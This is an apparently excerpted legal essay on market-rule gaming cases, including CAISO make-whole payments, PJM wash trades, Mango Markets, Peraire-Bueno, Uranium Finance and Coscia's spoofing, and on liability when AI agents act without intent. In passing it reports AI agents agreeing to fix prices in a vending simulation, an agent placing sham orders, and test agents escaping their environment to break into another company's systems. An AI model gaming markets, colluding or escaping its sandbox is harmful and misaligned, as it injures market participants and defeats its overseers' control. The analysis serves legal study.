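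JPMorgan admitted the facts, including the bids, the payments, and its traders' awareness of how the formula worked. It neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. The settlement shows how FERC interprets its rule against manipulation, but no court tested that interpretation.

The enforcement staff argued that the bids falsely appeared economic to the market software. The traders expected to lose money at market prices and wanted payments meant for plants that bid in good faith. CAISO received nothing extra in return. The low bids also displaced other power plants and changed market prices.

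The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, found this striking because the bids appeared to comply with CAISO's tariff and the payment formula left no room for discretion. FERC's staff found one breach in the Midwest, where the traders had told the market operator that a plant needed to run for at least 20 hours when it needed only four. For the other conduct, the staff relied on a general ban on fraud. FERC argued that nobody can list every possible scheme in advance and that conduct can deceive without a false statement.

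### Repairing the rule

A rule designer can also change the rule, and CAISO did so repeatedly. In January 2011, its staff noticed that make-whole payments for December had reached $16 million, up from a previous monthly range of $5 million to $11 million, according to CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011). By March, they had traced the increase to the new bids and CAISO's own formula. CAISO acknowledged that the tariff allowed both the high minimum price and the negative bids, and that the practice was profitable only because of CAISO's rule on counting revenue. It had adopted that rule before the market opened in 2009 because tests suggested that counting all scheduled revenue could underpay some plants.

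From 26 March 2011, CAISO counted all of a plant's day-ahead market revenue if the plant later ran below its schedule. CAISO estimated that overpayments linked to the bidding practice had totaled about $57 million over the previous seven months. FERC let the fix take effect without the usual 60 days' notice.

New variants appeared almost immediately. According to CAISO's account in FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011), the midnight strategy brought several units more than $100,000 a day each in extra payments. CAISO also reported that another strategy left plants unable to provide backup services they had already sold unless CAISO intervened manually and paid their asking price. That strategy cost $3.6 million over a total of 24 hours across five days. Another fix took effect on 23 June, one day after CAISO requested it.

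CAISO estimated that the repairs would cost honest plants little. If its new rule on plants that were slowing down or speeding up had applied in 2010, before the midnight strategy appeared, only nine units would have lost money, $88,000 in all. NRG, a power company, supported the changes but warned that a cap on payments for manual instructions might also limit payments to plants that had done nothing wrong. CAISO admitted that it could not fully close one of the gaps without substantially redesigning part of its market.

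JPMorgan's bids prompted four emergency rule changes and a fifth, expedited one in California and the Midwest in 2011 and 2012. Its traders could devise a new variant within weeks. An AI agent that tested bids continuously might need less time, which would make fixing the rules afterward less effective. In 2012, however, limits already in place on what a plant could charge when the grid needed it saved $227 million, almost all of it on JPMorgan's units, according to CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013).

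Changing a rule does not recover money already lost under it. CAISO recovered part of its money after it found a separate error in how it had applied its own formula, which CAISO (2011) reported to FERC. In June 2013, FERC allowed CAISO to reclaim an expected $52 million from power sellers for the period since April 2009, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013). About $35 million of that had gone to JPMorgan, which challenged the decision and then dropped the challenge as part of its settlement. CAISO did not have to prove that the sellers had deceived anyone, because it was correcting a misapplication of its rules. If a formula pays out exactly as written, its designer must show that the recipient did something wrong, which is harder.

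In January 2025, FERC approved changes to the same kind of payment for batteries, again to limit gaming (RTO Insider, *FERC Approves CAISO Energy Storage Bid Cost Recovery Changes*, 2025).

### The loophole defence

JPMorgan settled without arguing in court that it had merely used a loophole. Houlian Chen and the investment fund Powhatan Energy did make that argument about their trades in the PJM electricity market. Defendants in the Mango Markets and Peraire-Bueno cryptocurrency prosecutions later raised the same defence.

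Chen traded contracts whose value depends on how the price gap between two places changes from the day-ahead market to the real-time market. No electricity changes hands. Each trade came with a reservation on the transmission network, and PJM gave a credit to everyone who paid for transmission. PJM funded the credits from a surplus in what it charged for energy lost as heat in the power lines, and divided them in proportion to volume.

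Suppose the surplus is $2,000 and the total volume is 1,000 megawatt-hours, of which one trader has 100. He receives $200. If he adds 1,000 megawatt-hours of trades, he has 1,100 out of 2,000 and receives $1,100, while everyone else's credits fall from $1,800 to $900. He profits if the added trades cost him less than $900 in fees and losses.

Chen lost $176,000 in three hours on 30 May 2010 when prices moved against him. Two days later, he began pairing each trade from A to B with an equal trade from B to A, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015). The price movements cancelled out, but he still received the credits. Kevin Gates, one of Powhatan's founders, described this as the ability to "make money by moving electricity around in a circle".

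Powhatan called exploiting loopholes a "time-honored tradition" that helps markets by exposing their weaknesses, much as the Oslo traders had argued. It added that PJM could see every trade and that nobody was entitled to a particular share of the credits. Both defendants said the trades carried real risk, because PJM might reject one half of a pair and leave them with a genuine bet on prices. But FERC pointed out that one of Chen's companies scheduled more than 2.6 million megawatt-hours and PJM never rejected half of a pair.

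FERC also held that a trade can be unlawful even if the tariff doesn't prohibit it. Chen entered the two halves of each pair separately, so they looked like ordinary bets on prices. Together they were wash trades, meaning trades arranged to cancel each other out, and they earned credits that would otherwise have gone to other companies.

Powhatan's more serious objection was about fair warning. According to the National Law Review, Powhatan argued that penalties would be unconstitutional because nobody had told it that such trades were unlawful. People can obey only rules they can discover, and a general ban on fraud gives little guidance about an unusual trade. FERC replied that it had described wash trades as inherently fraudulent since 2003. That answer is reasonable for trades that cancel exactly, but it would not cover every clever use of a formula.

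FERC imposed penalties of $29.8 million on Chen, his two companies and Powhatan, and ordered them to return $4.7 million. Because they did not pay, FERC had to ask a federal court to uphold the penalties (*Petition for an Order Affirming*, 2015). Chen and his companies settled in 2021, paying $600,000 to PJM without admitting or denying a violation. Willkie's *Powhatan Update* (2021) puts that payment at less than 5% of what FERC had sought from them. Chen also accepted a two-year trading ban and agreed to testify against Powhatan, which Mondaq's *Powhatan Update* describes as the sole remaining defendant. The discount may reflect doubts about FERC's case, but it may equally reflect Chen's finances or the value of his testimony.

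### What separates Oslo from California

The two outcomes are not strictly comparable, because Norwegian judges had to decide whether two individuals deserved criminal punishment, while FERC settled a civil claim with a large bank.

Who bore the loss matters most. Timber Hill chose its program, could change it at any time and bore nearly all of the proven loss. CAISO wrote the payment formula, but electricity buyers paid the resulting costs. Webster's argument about accepted costs does not apply in California, because a market operator cannot agree to a loss on behalf of customers who never chose the formula. Chen's credits also came at the expense of other market users.

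Openness explains less than Webster's opinion suggests. The Oslo traders, JPMorgan and Chen all placed orders that the exchange or market operator could see, and FERC still treated the American trades as fraud. Tønder doubted that the trading was open even in Oslo, where other investors could see which broker placed the orders but not that one person was behind them. JPMorgan stands out because its traders did not mention make-whole payments when CAISO's market monitor asked them in March and April 2011 to explain their bids. CAISO later fined the bank $486,000 for handing over profit estimates late.

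The bids also conveyed different information. In Oslo, the small purchases mainly triggered a mechanical response in one firm's program, whereas CAISO's software used JPMorgan's bids to decide which plants in the state were cheapest to run, so a misleading bid took business from other plants. The bank could have replied that a bid is an offer, not a statement about costs, and that the tariff allowed bids as low as minus $30. That reply is weak when the bidder expects to buy most of the energy back and knows that the system will treat its bid as information about cost.

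Norwegian law, like American law, had a rule that could apply to gaming. Norway's ban on manipulation covered the Oslo trades on its face, and its regulator had never approved them, but Norwegian lawmakers had left room for exceptions. In the United States, Congress gave FERC its powers against manipulation in 2005, after the energy company Enron manipulated California's market, and told it to combat gaming. FERC announced in 2006 that it would not publish a complete list of forbidden schemes, so American traders had some warning that obeying the tariff might not be enough. FERC's rule also requires proof of intent, which is harder to find when an AI agent devises the strategy.

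The hypothetical marketplace whose ranking counts cancelled orders is closer to the California case than to the Oslo one, because the couriers bear the loss and each sham order falsely signals a customer. But online marketplaces generally have no regulator like FERC with broad power to punish gaming and return the proceeds, so the couriers would have to bring their own claim.

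## Is it a defence that the code allowed it?

JPMorgan's traders faced a written tariff and a regulator that could punish gaming, but traders on a blockchain market may face neither. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on the ledger that holds people's assets and carries out trades and withdrawals without human approval. Some platforms publish their code without any written terms, so a person who finds a way to make the program hand over other people's money can claim to have followed the only rules there were. Since 2024, three Manhattan juries have heard versions of that defence, all in cases where people, not AI agents, devised the strategy.

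### Mango Markets

Mango Markets let its users deposit cryptocurrency, bet on prices and borrow against the current market value of their bets. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite sides of a bet on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*. The price rose, and he borrowed against the winning account. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other account as it gained value. He took about $110 million, effectively everything on the platform.

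A hypothetical example shows why this was profitable. Suppose a platform lends 80% of a position's value, and a trader spends $1 million betting that an asset's price will rise and buying the asset to push the price up. The bet now shows a gain of $10 million, so the platform lends him $8 million. He then stops buying, the price collapses, and he abandons the bet and keeps the loan. He is at least $7 million better off, while the depositors who supplied the $8 million have a claim on a nearly worthless position.

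Four days after the trades, Eisenberg posted on Twitter that they were "legal open market actions". In April 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, for two unrelated reasons.

The two commodities counts failed because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. Federal defendants have a right to a trial in the district where the crime happened, and Eisenberg was not in New York when he traded. The only New York links prosecutors could show were one Mango user and a technology vendor that served one of the other exchanges. Subramanian still found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain the loans, and WilmerHale note that prosecutors in another district might be able to charge him for it. The Supreme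 Court had confirmed in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that prosecutors can retry a defendant whose conviction fails on this ground. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the government then had to decide whether to retry Eisenberg.

Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud on the merits. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the victim's decision. Prosecutors argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had implicitly represented that his collateral was valuable and that nobody had manipulated it. But Mango had no "rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing". It did not forbid manipulation or even require borrowers to repay. Subramanian therefore saw no basis for reading such a representation into a loan request.

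Eisenberg also argued more broadly that, because the platform was "permissionless and automatic", nothing he represented could have affected its decision to lend. Taken to its limit, that would mean nobody can defraud a machine, and an applicant could enter a false income on an automated loan form without committing fraud. The finding about Mango's missing rules is much narrower. English law rejects the broad argument, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a machine. An operator whose agent enters false information into another firm's system is therefore in a much weaker position than one whose agent only accepts the prices on offer.

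WilmerHale connects the ruling to other recent American decisions and concludes that courts are becoming reluctant to accept new theories of fraud between parties who owe each other no special duty. The firm still expects courts to support prosecutions over artificial prices or breaches of established market rules. That fits the Mango decision, in which the court rejected the implied promise but accepted that the trading was manipulation.

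### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

Pending trades on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, are often visible before they take effect, and some traders run bots that exploit this. In a "sandwich attack", a bot detects a user's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells immediately after the user's purchase goes through. The ordinary user therefore pays more, as 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026) explains.

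In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered trades as bait for these bots, which bought coins to resell moments later. The brothers then exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators use when they add transactions to the ledger. This let them change which trades went through, so the bots bought the coins but could not resell them. The bots' owners were left with coins that hardly anyone wanted, and the brothers made $25 million in about 12 seconds.

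Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It was the first federal prosecution over this kind of scheme. In a motion published by the law firm Steptoe (2024), the brothers argued that the indictment was unconstitutionally vague. Prosecutors dropped a fourth count in May 2025, according to Inner City Press (2025), after the defence argued that cryptocurrency was not "property" under the stolen-property statute.

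The jury heard three weeks of evidence and could not agree. Jurors told Judge Jessica Clarke that the case put them under great emotional strain, and some had broken down in tears, 凤凰网 reports. Clarke declared a mistrial in early November 2025. The prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*, while the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, supported the brothers' request.

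Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. She ruled that the prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, and added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). The brothers had sent some false data, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the falsified fields did not affect how the receiving software behaved. A false statement that could not change the outcome is not material, so it cannot support a fraud conviction.

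The brothers' criminal case is over because prosecutors cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a jury deadlocks, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977). They can appeal when a judge sets aside a guilty verdict, as in Eisenberg's case, because a successful appeal would restore the jury's verdict. Clarke kept her ruling narrow, saying she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

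### Uranium Finance

Uranium Finance was a cryptocurrency exchange where users traded from shared pools of coins that other users had deposited. In April 2021, Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, found two errors in its code. He used the first to collect about $1.4 million in rewards, far more than the exchange owed him, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million In Hacks*. He returned most of it after pressing Uranium to let him keep about $386,000 as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a security flaw. Prosecutors called this bounty a sham. Later that month, he used the second error to take about $53.3 million from 26 pools, and the exchange shut down for lack of funds.

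Much as at Mango, depositors lost their money because a program paid it out to someone who had given little in return. Spalletta's defence was similar too. In July 2026, he told the judge that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*.

But the prosecutors had charged Spalletta with computer fraud and money laundering, not wire fraud. Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* covers his lawyer's closing argument that he had not damaged the exchange. That argument and the ten-year maximum sentence match the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offence of knowingly sending code or commands to a computer and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a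 program, a system or information. A person can commit this offence without lying or stopping the computer from working.

The jury convicted Spalletta on both counts in October 2026 after deliberating for about two hours, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Jurors do not give reasons, but his messages can't have helped his defence. He had told someone that he "did a crypto heist" and that "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it".

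| Case | Amount taken | Who lost | Central charge | Result on that charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets | $110 million | Depositors | Wire fraud | Jury convicted, judge acquitted |
| Peraire-Bueno | $25 million | Owners of trading bots | Wire fraud | Jury deadlocked, judge acquitted |
| Uranium Finance | About $55 million | Depositors | Computer fraud | Jury convicted |

The choice of charge explains these results better than how much sympathy the victims deserved. The bots' owners may have deserved less because, a little like the brokerage in the Oslo robot case, they had chosen their own programs and were trying to profit from other people's trades. But Mango's depositors were as sympathetic as Uranium's, and the wire fraud charge failed anyway.

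Computer fraud charges would not necessarily have succeeded in the other two cases. Mango's program valued collateral at the market price, as its designers intended, so it would be hard to describe Eisenberg's loans as damage to a computer. The brothers did exploit a programming error, so their case is closer to Spalletta's, and Clarke's remark about uncharged crimes leaves the question open. Spalletta's conviction is also weak authority, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts and he can still appeal.

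### "Code is law"

The law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in the late 1990s. He meant that software can control what people do as effectively as a statute. Some cryptocurrency traders use the phrase to mean instead that a smart contract's code is the whole agreement between its users, so anything the code permits is allowed.

The strongest form of this defence rests on consent and fair warning. People who use such a platform have chosen a system in which nobody can refuse a valid transaction or reverse it later. They could have read the code, or paid someone to read it. If the code is not the agreement, a judge has to supply the missing terms after the event, and traders can complain, as Powhatan did, that they had no fair warning. The owners of the sandwich bots had themselves taken money from ordinary users by means that the software allowed, so they had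 little ground for demanding that everyone else follow unwritten rules. Daniel Marx, a lawyer for Anton Peraire-Bueno, said that the prosecution came from a fundamental misunderstanding of decentralised networks.

There is also an economic argument that leaving losses where they fall gives designers a strong reason to test their programs and users a reason to avoid platforms that don't. But users can rarely judge how well a platform has tested its programs. Uranium's own programmers missed the error that emptied its pools, so it is unrealistic to expect an ordinary depositor to have found it.

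The argument from consent has a similar weakness, because a program's behaviour can be evidence of a mistake as well as of what its users agreed to. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man closed his bank account, kept the card, and used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that was offline and could not check his account. The bank had programmed its machines to pay any cardholder who entered the correct PIN in that situation, and he argued that it had therefore consented. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for theft, because programming a machine to pay out did not amount to agreeing that a person without an account could take the money.

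Blockchain users have not always accepted that an action is legitimate because the code allowed it. In 2016, someone drained about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum whose terms gave its code priority over any written explanation. Most of the network adopted an altered ledger that returned the money. A minority objected that this broke the rules and carried on with the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

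Even a user who accepts a platform's code as binding does so only for dealings on that platform. Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO on other exchanges, and WilmerHale points out that the court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market rather than by what Mango's software permitted. The same limit would help the couriers in the marketplace example. They never agreed to let the ranking software decide how others may treat them, even though the marketplace accepted the sham orders from the seller's agent.

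"Code is law" is most convincing between professionals who know their programs are meant to exploit each other. It is much less convincing when the loss comes from an error nobody knew about, or falls on someone who never chose the system. AI agents may use the same reasoning without making these distinctions, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it agreed to fix prices in the vending simulation.

Rule designers can reduce this problem with little effort by putting their prohibitions in writing. A term that forbade borrowing against manipulated collateral would have given the Mango prosecutors the kind of rule that Subramanian could not find. The program would still have made the loans, but prosecutors could have argued far more easily that a borrower who broke the term had misrepresented his position.

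### Owing the money back

An acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove the crimes it charged. In a civil suit, a claimant normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and some grounds for recovery do not require proof that the defendant lied. Under the law of unjust enrichment, for example, a court can order a defendant to give up a gain it has no right to keep.

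Eisenberg has faced civil claims since January 2023, when the two main American financial market regulators and Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, each sued him. By then he had returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders had voted to approve. Mango Labs sought the remaining $47 million or so, arguing that he had obtained the deal by duress. Subramanian's decision does not settle that claim. The lack of a false statement would weaken an allegation of deceit, but it is no defence to unjust enrichment or duress. Subramanian's finding that Eisenberg manipulated the price could also help the claimants.

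In a civil suit, a defendant can use "code is law" as an argument about contract. A person who receives money under a valid contract can usually keep it, so the defendant will say that the code was the contract and that it authorised the payment. The claimant then has to show that the agreement did not cover what happened, or that a court can undo it, for example because of a mistake. That can be difficult even when the price was absurd, as the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* showed.

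A criminal conviction does not guarantee that victims get their money back. In February 2025, investigators seized about $31 million in cryptocurrency that they traced to the Uranium thefts, less than 60% of what Spalletta kept. He had spent some of the rest on collectibles, including about $500,000 on one Magic: The Gathering card. The exchange had no money left, so its depositors could not expect much from suing it.

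Uranium's depositors could instead sue the people who wrote the exchange's code. American courts have rejected one version of that claim. In *Risley v. Uniswap*, investors who had lost money on fraudulent tokens sued the developer of the exchange where they bought them. A federal appeals court said that "it defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under securities law for a user's misuse of the platform, and a Manhattan judge rejected the investors' remaining claims in March 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026). But Uniswap's code had worked as its developer intended, and the fraud lay in the tokens. Uranium's depositors would have a stronger complaint, because an error in the exchange's own code let Spalletta empty the pools. They would still have to persuade a court to compensate a purely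 economic loss.

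## Who is liable when the law requires intent and the agent has none?

Laws against fraud, market manipulation and hacking often contain an intent requirement, which makes conduct unlawful only if the person meant it or knew of it. Jonathan Spalletta's intent was easy to prove because he had told someone in writing that he exploited a bug in Uranium's code. Suppose he had told an AI agent to earn as much as it could from cryptocurrency, and the agent had found and exploited the bug without his knowledge. The depositors would have lost just as much, but prosecutors would have struggled to show that anyone meant to harm the exchange.

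Lawmakers include intent requirements partly because harmful and harmless acts can look identical. A trader may cancel an order because the price has moved or because he never wanted the trade, and only his purpose distinguishes the two. Intent requirements also protect people who might otherwise avoid lawful conduct for fear of breaking the law. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), cites *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats. The US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the sender had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, because people might otherwise censor themselves.

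Criminal law grades states of mind. A person acts purposely if he wants a result, knowingly if he is aware that he is causing it, and recklessly if he consciously takes an unjustified risk of it. Negligence requires no awareness.

### Where the intent goes missing

If the seller in the marketplace example had ordered from his own shop himself, planning to cancel, he would have known the orders were false. But he only told an agent to raise the shop's rank. The agent's developer has never heard of the shop, and the marketplace placed no orders. All three may have been careless, but none of them planned the sham orders.

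If the seller had given the job to an employee, a court could examine the employee's intent. American courts have attributed employees' intentions to their companies in criminal cases since 1909. They cannot do the same with software unless they first decide that software can have intentions. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can reply that its product has many legitimate uses.

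In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has since warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

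Weil's warning is most convincing for crimes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law used against Spalletta, has lesser offences for causing damage recklessly or even by accident, but these still require someone to have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. A civil claim for negligence requires no intent, so a company whose systems were damaged could still argue that the developer had tested its agents carelessly.

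The gap also narrows once the operator knows what the agent is doing, as when a seller sees hundreds of cancelled orders in the agent's records and leaves the agent running. This gives operators a reason not to read the records. Courts partly counter it by treating wilful blindness, a deliberate refusal to look at the obvious, as knowledge, but this doesn't cover an operator who never thought to check.

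### The man who ordered a decoy

When a person has written every step of a program, courts can look for intent in the program's design. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs to "spoof" futures markets in 2011. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it goes through. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the method using the example of a trader who wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. He places large orders to sell at $3.04, then $3.03 and so on, which makes corn look plentiful. The price falls, he buys at $3.00, and cancels the large orders within milliseconds. He can then reverse the method to sell at a higher price.

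Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks and earned him $1.4 million. He argued that the orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them. He also argued that his conduct was no different from that of high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs and was the prosecution's best witness, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as another trader accepted part of one, or once the small order went through. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders resulted in trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

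When regulators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a trader can legitimately place an order and cancel it because of some later event, but Coscia had never wanted the large orders to go through.

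Suppose Coscia had trained a program by trial and error and rewarded it only for profit. The program might have arrived at the same pattern without anyone specifying when to cancel, and no designer could have testified about decoys. The trading record would have looked just as suspicious, but it would not have shown what Coscia had planned. The Seventh Circuit relied on the evidence as a whole and said that no single item necessarily proved spoofing, so a prosecutor with only the trading record would have a much weaker case.

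### What a programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose state of mind counts when two programs trade with each other. It was a contract case about mistake, not a prosecution. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer collect prices from other exchanges. That program had placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied, so the list of available offers gradually emptied.

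The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed to trade and might not be able to repay. It automatically bought Ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best available price. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per Ether for when the program had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times their market value. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

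Under Singapore law, a contract may be void if one side made a mistake about its terms and the other side knew. B2C2's program had no knowledge, and Boonen, who wrote it, was unaware of the trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered what he knew between writing the program and the trades going through. They asked whether he realised, or should have realised, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to profit from that. He needed to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one.

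The court found that Boonen had set the price mainly to keep his program running and to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. He had not considered how customers with loans might be forced to buy. His choice was opportunistic but not sinister, so the contracts stood. Quoine, which had designed the rules, breached its own terms by reversing the trades, because those terms made completed orders irreversible, and it bore the loss from its own error.

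One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. His test was whether a reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong. A court could apply that test to any program, because it does not depend on what a programmer was thinking months earlier.

The majority repeatedly stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and that it could not develop its own responses. The majority's approach depends on this. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform…* records that the trial judge had also framed his rule for "deterministic computer programs". Boonen's knowledge was a sensible guide to the program's conduct because he had chosen the price himself.

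With a modern AI agent, that knowledge is divided between a developer who trained a general model without knowing about any particular marketplace and an operator who wrote a goal without knowing how the agent would reach it. A court could extend the Singapore test by asking whether the operator knew what type of thing its agent might do. After the vending machine simulations, many operators know that agents sometimes cheat. But knowing that an agent might misbehave is closer to recklessness or negligence than to the knowledge that fraud usually requires. Coscia and Boonen are therefore useful precedents when the operator writes the harmful method into the instructions, but poor ones when the method surprises the operator.

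### Judging the effect

Another solution is to judge the trade itself rather than the trader's intent. The main definition of manipulation in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers misleading signals and artificial prices without mentioning intent. Under that definition, a regulator could fine a firm whose program had taught itself to spoof, regardless of what anyone at the firm had planned.

Purpose can still matter, as it did in Oslo, because a trader who relies on the regulation's excuse for accepted practices must establish legitimate reasons. The firm, which has the program and its records, must therefore explain an odd trade. European countries must also make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional, so the gap remains for criminal punishment.

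An effects test could catch innocent conduct. Any large purchase moves the price, and an honest trader sometimes cancels a large order just after a small one goes through. One cancelled order therefore proves little, but a regulator can reasonably demand an explanation when a program completes its small orders hundreds of times more often than its large ones.

This approach is little help to the couriers in the marketplace example, because it relies on a special statute and a regulator that can see every order.

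### A standard for the people behind the agent

As a general solution, Ayres and Balkin propose treating AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and judging the people and companies that use them by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. Where a person would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, those who design, maintain and use an AI program should have to take reasonable care. Where people already owe a higher duty, such as a financial adviser's duty to put clients first, the same duty should apply when a program does the work. Otherwise, a firm could lower its legal obligations by replacing its staff with software.

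Their main argument is that intent requirements exist to protect human freedom. A person who fears prosecution may give up lawful speech or trade, but a program has no freedom to lose and cannot be intimidated. This argument is persuasive for the program but does not fully account for its operator. A small shop may stop using agents if any misstep could lead to a fraud claim. Requiring only reasonable care eases that worry, because a careful shop would not be liable, but the shop would still have to guess what a court will consider careful.

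Ayres and Balkin also suggest that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They present this as the mirror image of the objective standard, but the choice between them could decide the couriers' claim. If the law requires only reasonable care from the seller, the couriers have a negligence claim, which the rule against compensating pure economic loss may defeat. If a court instead presumes that the agent knew its orders were false and attributes that knowledge to the seller, the couriers can argue deceit, which does cover purely financial losses. The seller would then be liable for a lie it neither told nor knew about, which is a severe result if it took every sensible precaution.

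Later writers have tried to decide when that result is fair. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang would use an agent's visible pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent, then trace that pursuit to the people whose choices shaped it. An agent's records may make this practical. In the vending simulations, Claude Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was illegal and later considered proposing it under another name. That is better evidence of intent than prosecutors have against many people, but it concerns the agent's intent and would not show that the vending machine's owner wanted a cartel.

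Legislators have considered applying a version of the objective standard to finance. A 2023 Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, would have dropped the intent requirement for breaches of securities law involving AI unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Its sponsors called for strict liability with an exception, but in practice this resembles negligence with the burden of proof reversed, which would greatly help a victim who cannot see how the operator configured its agent.

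European law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to have systems and controls to prevent their programs from being used for market abuse. A firm can breach this duty by having poor controls, whatever its traders intended.

### Yadav's objection

Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit algorithmic trading badly. A firm sets up its program before it starts trading, so the trades can look manipulative even though nobody intended them to be. Negligence requires courts to tell careful design from careless design, but reasonable care may be hard to define for programs that trade in fractions of a second. Even good programs make errors, and a small error can spread through connected markets and cause huge losses. Strict liability requires no proof of intent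 or carelessness, but it makes firms pay for harm they could not have prevented, perhaps more than they can afford, and it may drive useful traders out of the market.

This is a serious problem for Ayres and Balkin, because their proposal depends on courts being able to work out what reasonable design looks like. That is hardest when many programs react to each other, as in a sudden market crash, and no single firm could have predicted the outcome. The couriers' case is much simpler because the seller could have required a person to approve bulk orders, and the delay would not have harmed any market. A judge can decide whether that precaution was reasonable without understanding how a language model works.

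### Barring the excuse

California's AB 316 takes a more modest approach and stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. The law, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". Parties can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

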